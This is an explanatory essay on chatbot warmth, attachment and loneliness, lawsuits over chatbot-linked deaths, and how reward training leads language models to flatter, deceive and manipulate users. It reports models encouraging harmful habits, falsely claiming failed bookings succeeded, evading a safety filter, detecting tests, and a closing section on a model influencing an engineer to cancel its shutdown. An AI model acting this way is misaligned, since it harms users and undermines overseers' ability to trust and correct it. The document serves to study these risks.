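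The chatbots were five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model made by Meta. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that went with "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, and acting invested in the user. Adding this pattern, called a steering vector, while the model wrote made it warmer, and subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Changing the amount let the researchers control how warm the model was.

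The table compares people who had the warmer versions with people who had the colder ones. All the differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100:

| What people reported | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
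| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

Warmth caused some attachment, but the average effect was modest, and most people still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. People's comfort in sharing personal information averaged 68 across all versions, including the cold ones, so they seem to need little encouragement to confide.

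Attachment and enjoyment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting, and people liked the model less when it was friendlier than that. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored 0.28 on a scale where 0 was Llama's normal behaviour, 0.5 was the setting that produced the most attachment, and 1 was the warmest setting.

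People's enjoyment of the chatbots faded faster than their attachment to them. In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was only four points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

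In one study, 23% of participants were placed in a group whose liking for the chatbot fell while their sadness at parting from it grew. For every 23 people given a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, an estimated one more person would show this pattern, or one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects. These estimates are less alarming than they sound. Ratings drift up and down anyway, so some people would land in that group by chance. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and that kind of sadness is very different from being unable to stop using it.

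At the end of the study, the researchers also let people stay a little longer to say goodbye, and 44% did. The odds of staying were about half as high after a single conversation. That comparison is not randomised, but it suggests that the month had created something more than politeness. On average, though, people were about as likely to say goodbye to a colder chatbot as to a warmer one.

The experiment also varied whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. People noticed the difference, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without, but memory had almost no effect on enjoyment, and its effects on attachment were mostly too small to detect. Warm versions with no memory still seemed 13 points more personal than cold ones. The five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that repeated use affected closeness more than personalisation did, and the LessWrong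 author fell for a character that forgot what he had said half an hour earlier.

One result bears directly on Nathan's test of whether Caleb will feel that Ava is conscious. After a month, people who had the warmer versions rated AI as seeming more conscious by 11 points. Their belief that AI really is conscious was 4.9 points higher, though most still did not believe it. The versions differed only in how they talked, so the difference in people's opinions did not come from evidence about what goes on inside a machine. A single conversation had no detectable effect on the belief a month later.

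### Warmth and false beliefs

People sometimes avoid contradicting someone they care about, and training can give language models a similar tendency. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after they were trained to sound warmer. The warmer models made more mistakes and were more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs, especially when the user's message expressed sadness.

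The researchers had tried to change only the tone. Their instructions for writing warmer replies called for empathy, reassurance and the manner of a trusted friend, but also for preserving every factual detail. So training on false statements was not what made the models unreliable. A plausible explanation is that the models learned from the warm replies to acknowledge and validate people's feelings, and then did the same with their beliefs. Validating feelings and validating beliefs often go together in human writing.

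Training on users' approval can also produce this kind of agreement, which is called sycophancy when it comes at the expense of accuracy. This matters for attachment because sad people have more reason to seek out a warm chatbot and, on this evidence, are also more likely to have a mistake confirmed by one. Someone who believes that all her friends secretly dislike her, for example, needs a chatbot that can challenge that belief.

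Ava is warm, but she catches Caleb in small lies and tells him he is wrong about Nathan. Charlotte attracted the LessWrong author by answering back. In both cases, being challenged seems to have made the machine feel more like a person.

### Loneliness as cause and as effect

Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier than light users. Chatbots may make people lonely, for instance by taking up time they would have spent with friends, or lonely people may turn to chatbots. Both can be true, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two effects.

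Short-term experiments mostly find that chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier project led by De Freitas, found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos or doing nothing did not help. Another of its experiments found a reduction over a week. This seemed to be mainly because people felt listened to attentively and understood. People also underestimated how much better the conversation would make them feel.

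That comparison used a stranger, who is easier for a chatbot to match than a friend. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews this work and describes the relief as temporary. It also cites a study in which texting a randomly chosen fellow participant every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion did. The comparison was not quite even, because the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

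Fang and colleagues ran a longer study, lasting four weeks, with less encouraging results. On average, loneliness fell very slightly, and so did the time people spent socialising. But every participant used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers say that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

In the trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it at the end. Participants were asked to chat for at least five minutes a day and chose how much more to do, so this doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness. The analysis adjusts for how lonely each person was at the start, so the result isn't simply due to lonelier people chatting more. But something during the month, such as a break-up, could have made a person both lonelier and more inclined to chat.

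The format and topic, which the researchers assigned, made only small differences, of about 0.1 or less on scales that run to 4 or 5. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because the format affected how long people chatted, and adjusting for that time can distort the results.

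Kirk and colleagues ran the best test of whether a chatbot's warmth harms or helps people over a month, and found neither harm nor benefit. The warmer versions lifted people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the colder ones, but this advantage shrank over the weeks. At the end there was no detectable difference in loneliness and social connection, or in depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small.

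The topic of conversation may matter more than the chatbot's warmth. People assigned to discuss their emotions and personal lives ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics. Those who discussed emotions were no worse off than a separate group who talked to the chatbot only once, while those who discussed politics were better off than that group. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed benefit rather than direct harm, although they did not randomly assign people to the single conversation or the full month.

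For a typical adult who chats for a few minutes a day, the randomised evidence doesn't support the claim that chatbots either worsen loneliness or provide lasting relief from it. The trials provide little evidence about people who talk to a companion for five hours a night, or about teenagers, since the participants were adults. In a survey of 1,060 teenagers cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support. Average results can also hide serious harm to a few people, such as those the lawsuits concern.

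### Lawsuits over harm to young users

Families in the United States have sued several chatbot companies over the deaths or injuries of their children. The best-known case began in 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, Google and Google's parent company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the complaint alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a character in *Game of Thrones*, and that the company neither offered help nor told his mother when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Character.AI has said that it takes safety seriously, and it has set new limits on what minors can do.

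Character.AI and Google agreed early in 2026 to settle several such suits, from families in Colorado, Florida, Texas and New York. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the allegations are true. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. It hopes to sell the business by the end of the year, and if no suitable buyer appears, it will close the platform, which has more than 20 million monthly users. Forty state attorneys general then gave notice that any sale must address unresolved concerns about safety and privacy. The National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026) reports that one of those concerns is the company's store of users' emotional and health-related disclosures, which another company may acquire in the sale.

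The suits against OpenAI concern ChatGPT, which the company does not sell as a companion. Matt and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that the chatbot validated his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his life. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it argues that if anything "caused" the death, Adam's misuse of the product was part of the cause.

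In February 2026 a California judge ordered twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', to proceed together in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that of the eight cases described in the request for that order, five concerned deaths and two concerned minors. The order means the cases share enough questions to be handled together, and it is not a ruling on their merits.

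Families were still filing cases in the autumn. In October the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued OpenAI over his suicide in April. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their allegations that conversations about Stoic philosophy drifted towards nihilism over three months, and that nobody alerted his parents when he asked directly about ending his life. In November a family sued Google over a 13-year-old girl who had used its Gemini chatbot on a school laptop. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, says she exchanged thousands of messages a month with the chatbot and that it helped her plan her suicide and hide her distress. That case has moved to a federal court.

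Chat records can be fairly reliable evidence of what a chatbot wrote, though complaints quote the worst passages and companies point to others, such as referrals to crisis lines. It is much harder to establish whether those messages caused a death, because that depends on what the young person would have done without them. The settlements, the bankruptcy and the San Francisco order did not resolve that question. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Such rulings let a case go forward, but the families still have to prove their claims.

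The allegations also differ in how much they involve attachment. Setzer's family describes a romance. Habib's parents say the danger came from a long conversation about ideas and a failure to alert anyone. That could happen to someone who felt nothing for the chatbot.

### Whether attachment makes people act

Ava needs Caleb to love her only because she needs him to open a door. His attachment would be of little use to her if it made him sad to part from her but no more willing to help. Very few studies have tested whether attachment to a chatbot makes people more willing to comply with its requests.

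Among studies of people who knew they were talking to a machine, the trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to the situation in Ex Machina. To measure reliance, participants were asked whether they acted on the chatbot's advice or used its information, and warmth raised their scores by 2.7 points. But the measure also covered wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, so scores could have risen without anyone acting on what it said. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, perhaps because advice about a quarrel with a sister is easier to act on than a conversation about tax. Unlike Ava, who wants something for herself, the chatbots were offering advice for the user's benefit.

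*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studies romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks winning a stranger's trust before asking for money. In its experiment, people built a relationship by text with either a human or a language model posing as one. They trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators.

That is a large gap, and greater trust may well explain it. But the experiment compared two kinds of partner, not attached people with unattached ones, and the model may have been better at asking. Models also persuade people to sign petitions and give money within minutes, without any relationship. And the participants thought they were talking to a person, whereas Caleb knows Ava is a machine.

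In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), participants had a three-way text conversation with one AI agent that argued for a position and another that played a fellow listener. Their attitudes changed most when the conversation had begun with an icebreaker and the second agent was persuaded. A little rapport may therefore make people easier to persuade, although an icebreaker falls well short of attachment and people don't necessarily act on a changed attitude.

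Records of ordinary use suggest that people rarely comply with chatbots in harmful ways. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's Claude and looked for signs that the chatbot had distorted what people believed, valued or did. It found evidence that people had acted in such distorted ways in 0.018% of conversations, which would still be about 18,000 a day if there were a hundred million conversations daily. The problems were more common when users showed signs of vulnerability, and roughly one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. But a chat log rarely records what someone did after closing the app, and vulnerable people might make more bad decisions with any adviser.

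The remaining evidence comes from individual cases. Lemoine said that LaMDA asked him for a lawyer and that he invited one to his house to talk to it. A Meta chatbot with a flirtatious persona told Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired man with cognitive impairments, that it was real and invited him to an address. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* recounts that he fell on the way there and died of his injuries. He apparently believed that a woman was waiting for him.

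The case of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in October 2025, most resembles the film. In a suit against Google, his family alleges that Gemini called him its husband, persuaded him that it was a conscious being in digital captivity, and told him he had been chosen to free it. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* reports that, according to the complaint, he drove for more than 90 minutes with knives to intercept a truck supposedly carrying a robot body, but no truck came. The complaint also says that the chatbot later encouraged his suicide. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* quotes a statement from Google saying that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times.

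If the complaint is accurate, a man attempted something drastic because a chatbot he loved asked him to. It would still be unclear how much he acted out of love and how much out of delusion, since he also allegedly believed that federal agents were following him. In Ex Machina, Caleb can more easily tell what is real, because he can see through the glass that Ava is captive.

A direct test would have some people use a warm chatbot for a month and others a cold one, as Kirk and colleagues did. Both chatbots would then ask the user to make the same sacrifice for someone else's benefit. Researchers could not ethically ask participants to risk their jobs as Caleb does, but they could ask for a small donation, which would show whether a month of warmth makes people any more likely to comply.

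## How a system can learn to manipulate without being told to

Nathan arranged the house so that Ava could escape only by winning someone over. A chatbot company may train its models to earn good ratings or long conversations without any such plan for its users, and users who are attached to a chatbot may provide both. This training can make manipulative replies more frequent even though no one asked for them. In the UK political experiments, by contrast, researchers deliberately trained models to persuade.

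### Why influencing a user can pay

In reinforcement learning, a chatbot's action is a reply, and its score might come from a thumbs-up or from the user sending another message. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the usual mathematical description for recommenders, the programs that choose which posts, videos or articles to show someone, and the same description fits a chatbot.

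At each turn, numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the system starts from a state, which includes what it has on record about the user. It takes an action and receives a reward, written rₜ. The action also affects which state comes next, and a transition function gives the probability of each possibility. Training aims to make this sum as large as possible on average:

r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + g³·r₃ + …

The discount factor g is a number from 0 to just under 1 that sets how much future rewards count. If g is 0.5, a reward on the next turn counts half as much as the same reward now, and one two turns away counts a quarter as much. If g is 0, only the present turn counts. Mathematicians call the average an "expected" sum because nobody can be certain how a user will react.

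A user's mood, beliefs and interests affect how she rates the next reply, and each reply can change them. The value of a reply therefore has two parts:

value of a reply = reward now + g × value of the turns that follow

A system trained to maximize total reward over time can learn to give a reply that brings less reward now if it changes the user in a way that makes later replies bring more. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing someone's opinions to get more clicks later. A user's return adds to the total in the same way whether she comes back because the advice was good or because she no longer trusts her own judgement.

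### A worked example

Suppose an honest reply earns 0.7 at every turn. A manipulative reply, perhaps one suggesting that the user's friends don't really understand her, earns only 0.6 because it makes her uneasy. But it also makes her dependent on the chatbot, and every later turn earns 0.9. If the conversation has no fixed end, the two totals are:

always honest: 0.7 + 0.7g + 0.7g² + … = 0.7 ÷ (1 − g)

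manipulate first: 0.6 + 0.9g + 0.9g² + … = 0.6 + 0.9g ÷ (1 − g)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − g) does not change which is larger. The honest total becomes 0.7, and the manipulative total becomes 0.6 × (1 − g) + 0.9g, or 0.6 + 0.3g. The manipulative total is larger when 0.6 + 0.3g is more than 0.7, which happens when g is above one third.

| Discount factor g | Total for honesty | Total for manipulation |
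|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 1/3 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 7.00 | 8.70 |

During training, the system produces various replies, some of them slightly manipulative by chance, and the ones that lead to higher total reward become more frequent. Manipulative replies can therefore become more common without the system working out that manipulation raises its reward.

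The result depends on the invented numbers and on how long the user stays. If she left after two turns, g would have to be above one half for manipulation to score higher than honesty. The example also assumes that honesty never raises later ratings. If good advice made her trust the chatbot and rate later turns at 0.9 too, manipulation would not score higher at any value of g.

To test whether a system exploits its influence, Kasirzadeh and Evans propose comparing what it learned with what the same training would have produced if its actions had no effect on the user's preferences. In that case, the manipulative reply in the example would earn 0.6 now and nothing extra later, so training would never favour it. If training does favour it, the reason must be its effect on the user.

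### When only the present turn counts

In this example, a learner that counts only the present turn chooses the honest reply, because that reply earns 0.7 and the alternative earns 0.6. Training on one reply at a time removes the reward for making someone dependent, but it fails as a safeguard when a user gives higher ratings to flattery.

Suppose the user shows the chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. Pointing out the flaw earns 0.7, and calling the plan brilliant earns 0.8. A learner with g = 0 will learn to praise the plan. This wouldn't count as user tampering under the test above, since flattery would earn more even if it left the user unchanged. But she may believe something false about her plan and lose money on it.

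If the business failed and the user then rated the chatbot at 0.5 on every later turn, a learner with a high g would do better to mention the flaw. A long horizon can therefore discourage flattery but encourage dependence, and a short one can do the reverse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues similarly, but more formally, that under weak conditions a long enough horizon always creates some incentive to influence the user, and that shortening it can create others.

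### Which preferences the reward should reflect

Carroll and Foote's team use θ for a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the reward for an action depend on θ. In their example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the idea at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But that exposure also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each further one at +100. Over more than two turns, converting him scores highest.

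Holding the system to Bob's original preferences would fix his case, since under them it should leave him alone, but the same rule can harm someone whose original preferences are bad for him. A therapy chatbot that keeps serving the preferences a troubled user had on the first day may encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. The researchers compared eight ways of defining the system's goal, and each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system would often do best by doing nothing.

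Personalised training makes this choice more pressing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports such training but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' preferences towards what is profitable and then appears to be simply giving them what they want. The paper argues that this could happen but provides no measurements.

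### Games in which a machine steered people

The mathematics shows when a system would benefit from influencing people, but the system also has to find a way to influence real people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that a fairly simple system can do this, at least in games. They trained a neural network to predict how people play a game, then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to steer the simulated player. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

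In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley face appeared when they won a cent. The adversary's goal was to make them prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It mostly placed the target square's rewards on turns when the person was likely to choose that square, and used up the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose it and so unlikely to see them. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

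In the second game, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of mistakes over 350 turns from 9.5 to 11.7 just by changing when the rare symbols appeared.

The third game is more like what Ava does. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any amount with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to repay. When its goal was to make as much money as possible, it began with generous repayments, which built trust, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. The researchers had not told it to win trust first. Another version, rewarded for a fair outcome, also started generously but used the larger investments to even out the two players' earnings.

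The adversary in these experiments was assigned the goal of steering real people. The results show that a system can discover manipulative methods without instruction, but not that manipulation arises as a side effect of some other goal. Some people also seem hard to steer. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied adversarial rewards in the same two kinds of task, choosing between options and holding back a key press, and classed 36% of the people as resistant. How a person tended to choose beforehand predicted how susceptible they were, with a correlation of −0.60.

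### Recommenders that change what people like

Researchers studied manipulation as a side effect in recommender systems before they studied it in chatbots. Platforms usually train recommender systems to get clicks or likes, and by the early 2020s large platforms had begun to train some of theirs for long-term engagement instead of the next click alone.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. The researchers added a simple form of polarisation, in which seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side. The recommender got a reward only for clicks.

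With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before switching to left-wing ones, which they now clicked on more than they would have at the start. As in the worked example, it got fewer clicks at first in exchange for more later. It didn't do this to centrists.

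The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, and they describe it as greatly simplified. The experiment shows that a learner will exploit such an effect if one exists, but it can't show how strong the effect is in real readers.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared long-term and short-sighted recommenders, also with simulated users. Both drove users with varied tastes towards the same tastes, but the long-term one did so more. The researchers used the drift in tastes when users saw random items as a benchmark, and found that a recommender penalised for departing too far from it could still keep users engaged. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence of this kind happens in practice.

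### Chatbots that single out a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the closest experiment on language models. They began with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. The model held conversations with simulated users, which were other language models, and received something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on the ratings and repeated the process several times. In the first experiments, every simulated user could be won over by bad behaviour:

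| Conversation | Turns | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | 1 | Encourage the habit |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | 1 | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | 2 | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of travelling |
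| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | 2 | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user goes ahead |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The one-turn conversations show the flattery problem, because the rating came straight after the reply. The smoking case is closer to the worked example. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who took the harmful step enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to get users to take that step. The researchers admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

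It is also unrealistic that every troubled user would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues made only some users in the first kind of conversation susceptible, or "gameable", and reduced their share to 2%. The model learned to encourage the harmful habits of that 2% while still giving the others sensible advice. It could distinguish the two groups by background details about each user. These details suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

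A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement scores 0.9 with them and 0.2 with everyone else, while good advice scores 0.5 and 0.7. If the chatbot must treat everyone alike, encouragement averages 0.214 and good advice 0.696, so training favours good advice. If it can tell the groups apart, it can encourage the 2% and advise the rest, which averages 0.704. The gain is tiny, but training still favours this approach because it doesn't lower the score with other users.

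An average test score would also barely change. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often didn't show that the trained models were worse, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference from the original model disappeared. Nathan chose Caleb as a likely target before Ava spoke to him, but nobody chose the targets in this simulation. Training alone produced a model that treated susceptible users differently.

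The researchers also let a model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and sometimes described misleading the user for the user's own benefit. It rarely included an openly harmful motive. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, so this is weak evidence about intent. But it suggests that looking for a stated plan to exploit people would miss many cases.

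In this study, training a system to plan over up to ten turns produced about as much harmful behaviour as training it over one or two. Williams and colleagues think this was because their training over more turns was unstable. With a better method, a system might well learn strategies that theirs did not.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known real case, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it praise and agree with people far too readily. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the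 problem, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked good alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That matches the worked example, in which the learner that counts only the present turn praises a bad business plan.

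The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reactions. If ratings helped cause the problem, a trial that relied on users' approval was unlikely to reveal it.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted this result. *Fortune* (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, who pointed out that the company's written rules prohibited sycophancy. *Fortune* also reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback, and found differences that might be another explanation for the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten those instructions to reduce the flattery, so the differences could be the result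 of that fix.

This episode is the strongest evidence that rewards can push a chatbot towards telling real people what they want to hear, but it was not an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal. The episode also does not show the model making people dependent in order to get more reward later.

### Training to win an audience

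Businesses and campaigns may train models on sales or votes instead of ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this leads to dishonesty. They had two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, who compared pairs of messages and picked a favourite from each. The researchers then trained each model on the winners. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

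GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after the second version of the training:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
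| Social media posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The trained models behaved worse in nine of the ten comparisons, even though they had instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model said the case was silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. In a post about a bombing, it raised the number of dead from 78 to 80.

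El and Zou's summary makes the changes sound larger than they were. It reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, but that figure is for Qwen, whose disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's disinformation fell, although its posts became more popular. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.3% to 2.4% of pitches.

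The experiment gives fairly good evidence that competing for an audience can make a model somewhat less honest, even when nobody directly rewards dishonesty. But Llama's result on social media shows that this doesn't always happen, and most of the behaviour is closer to ordinary advertising than to emotional manipulation.

### Simulated users and real ones

Much of this evidence comes from simulated users, who may give in more easily than real people, as in the CogManip benchmark. The studies differ in how far they tested this:

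| Work | What the system learned from | Result with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | A model of how people play | Steered choices in three games |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Simulated readers | Not tested |
| Carroll, Dragan and colleagues | Simulated users of a recommender | Not tested |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated chatbot users | Not tested |
| El and Zou | Simulated audiences | People preferred the trained model's sales pitches |
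| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Several signals, including real users' ratings | Flattered ChatGPT users |

Where researchers tested real people, the simulations predicted the results reasonably well. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary got its simulated players to choose the target square 76% of the time and real players 70%. El and Zou asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after training, and people chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the share in the simulation. Participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and El and Zou did not test whether false claims were the reason for their choices. Nor did they test the political messages or social media posts on real people.

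But the simulation has to resemble people in the right way. Dezfouli and colleagues took an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm and tested it against their model of human players. Its success rate was only 58%. A strategy that exploits the quirks of a simulated user could similarly fail on a real one.

Williams and colleagues answer that their result requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. They also point to an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were judging correctness, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. It is still unknown how many people would.

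Real users can also leave. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which examined users' online discussions, found that some people who noticed flattery stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. In the worked example, with g at 0.9, manipulation would stop being worthwhile if more than about 21% of users noticed it and left for good. The risk of losing users gives a company that values long-term use some protection against crude manipulation, but less against manipulation that users don't notice and so wouldn't discuss online.

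### Rewards other than approval, and filters

Companies also train on signals other than approval, and these can outweigh it. Suppose that calling a flawed business plan brilliant scores 0.8 for approval and 0.3 for accuracy, while honest criticism scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and accuracy has weight 1 − w, flattery scores higher overall only when 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.7w + 0.9(1 − w), which requires w to be above 6/7, or about 86%.

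This protection works only if the accuracy score reflects the problem. If the evaluators barely notice the flaw in the plan and score the flattering reply only 0.02 lower for accuracy than the honest one, the flattering reply gets the higher total score once approval has more than about 17% of the weight. The GPT-4o episode suggests that a company can also shift the balance by accident when it adds a new signal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that current training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, but that evidence is limited on how much this and other factors will increase manipulation.

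A company can also filter out bad conversations before training on them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge each conversation and remove the ones that looked harmful, even if the simulated user had rated them highly. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. Mixing in ordinary safety training did less, even when it made up to 75% of the data. It also improved the models' scores on standard tests, which made them look safer than they were.

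Filters failed in two ways. In the conversations about harmful habits, the judge removed most of the bad replies, but the model still learned to encourage the habits from borderline cases it missed. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel to New York in such weather, which the judge was less likely to flag. Customers are also less likely to notice this tactic, since they will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist but have little reason to suspect the chatbot if they decide to stay at home.

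## Machines that influence people for ends of their own

Ava manipulates Caleb because she wants to escape, and she has no more use for him once she is out. A model that learned to flatter users because approval raised its score in training may do so without pursuing any goal.

A real system could influence someone in this way only if it had a goal the person did not share, understood its situation well enough to see that the person could help or hinder it, and was in contact with them.

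Contact is the easiest of these to get. People talk to chatbots every day, and companies also use language models as agents, which carry out tasks through software and can send emails or post messages without a person approving each one. But most users could do little to help a model that was trying to get free. The programmer who fell for Charlotte had to tell the character that he had no access to the model's code. A model would gain more by influencing people with authority over it, such as an engineer who can cancel a shutdown.

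Ava knows where the cameras are, how to cut the power and what Nathan is like. A language model can learn similar things from the emails and files people give it. Some models also detect when a situation looks like a test, and Anthropic reported signs of this in some of its 2026 audits.

Showing that a model has a goal is much harder. A chatbot can write that it longs to be free without ever trying to become free.

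### Why many goals make freedom useful

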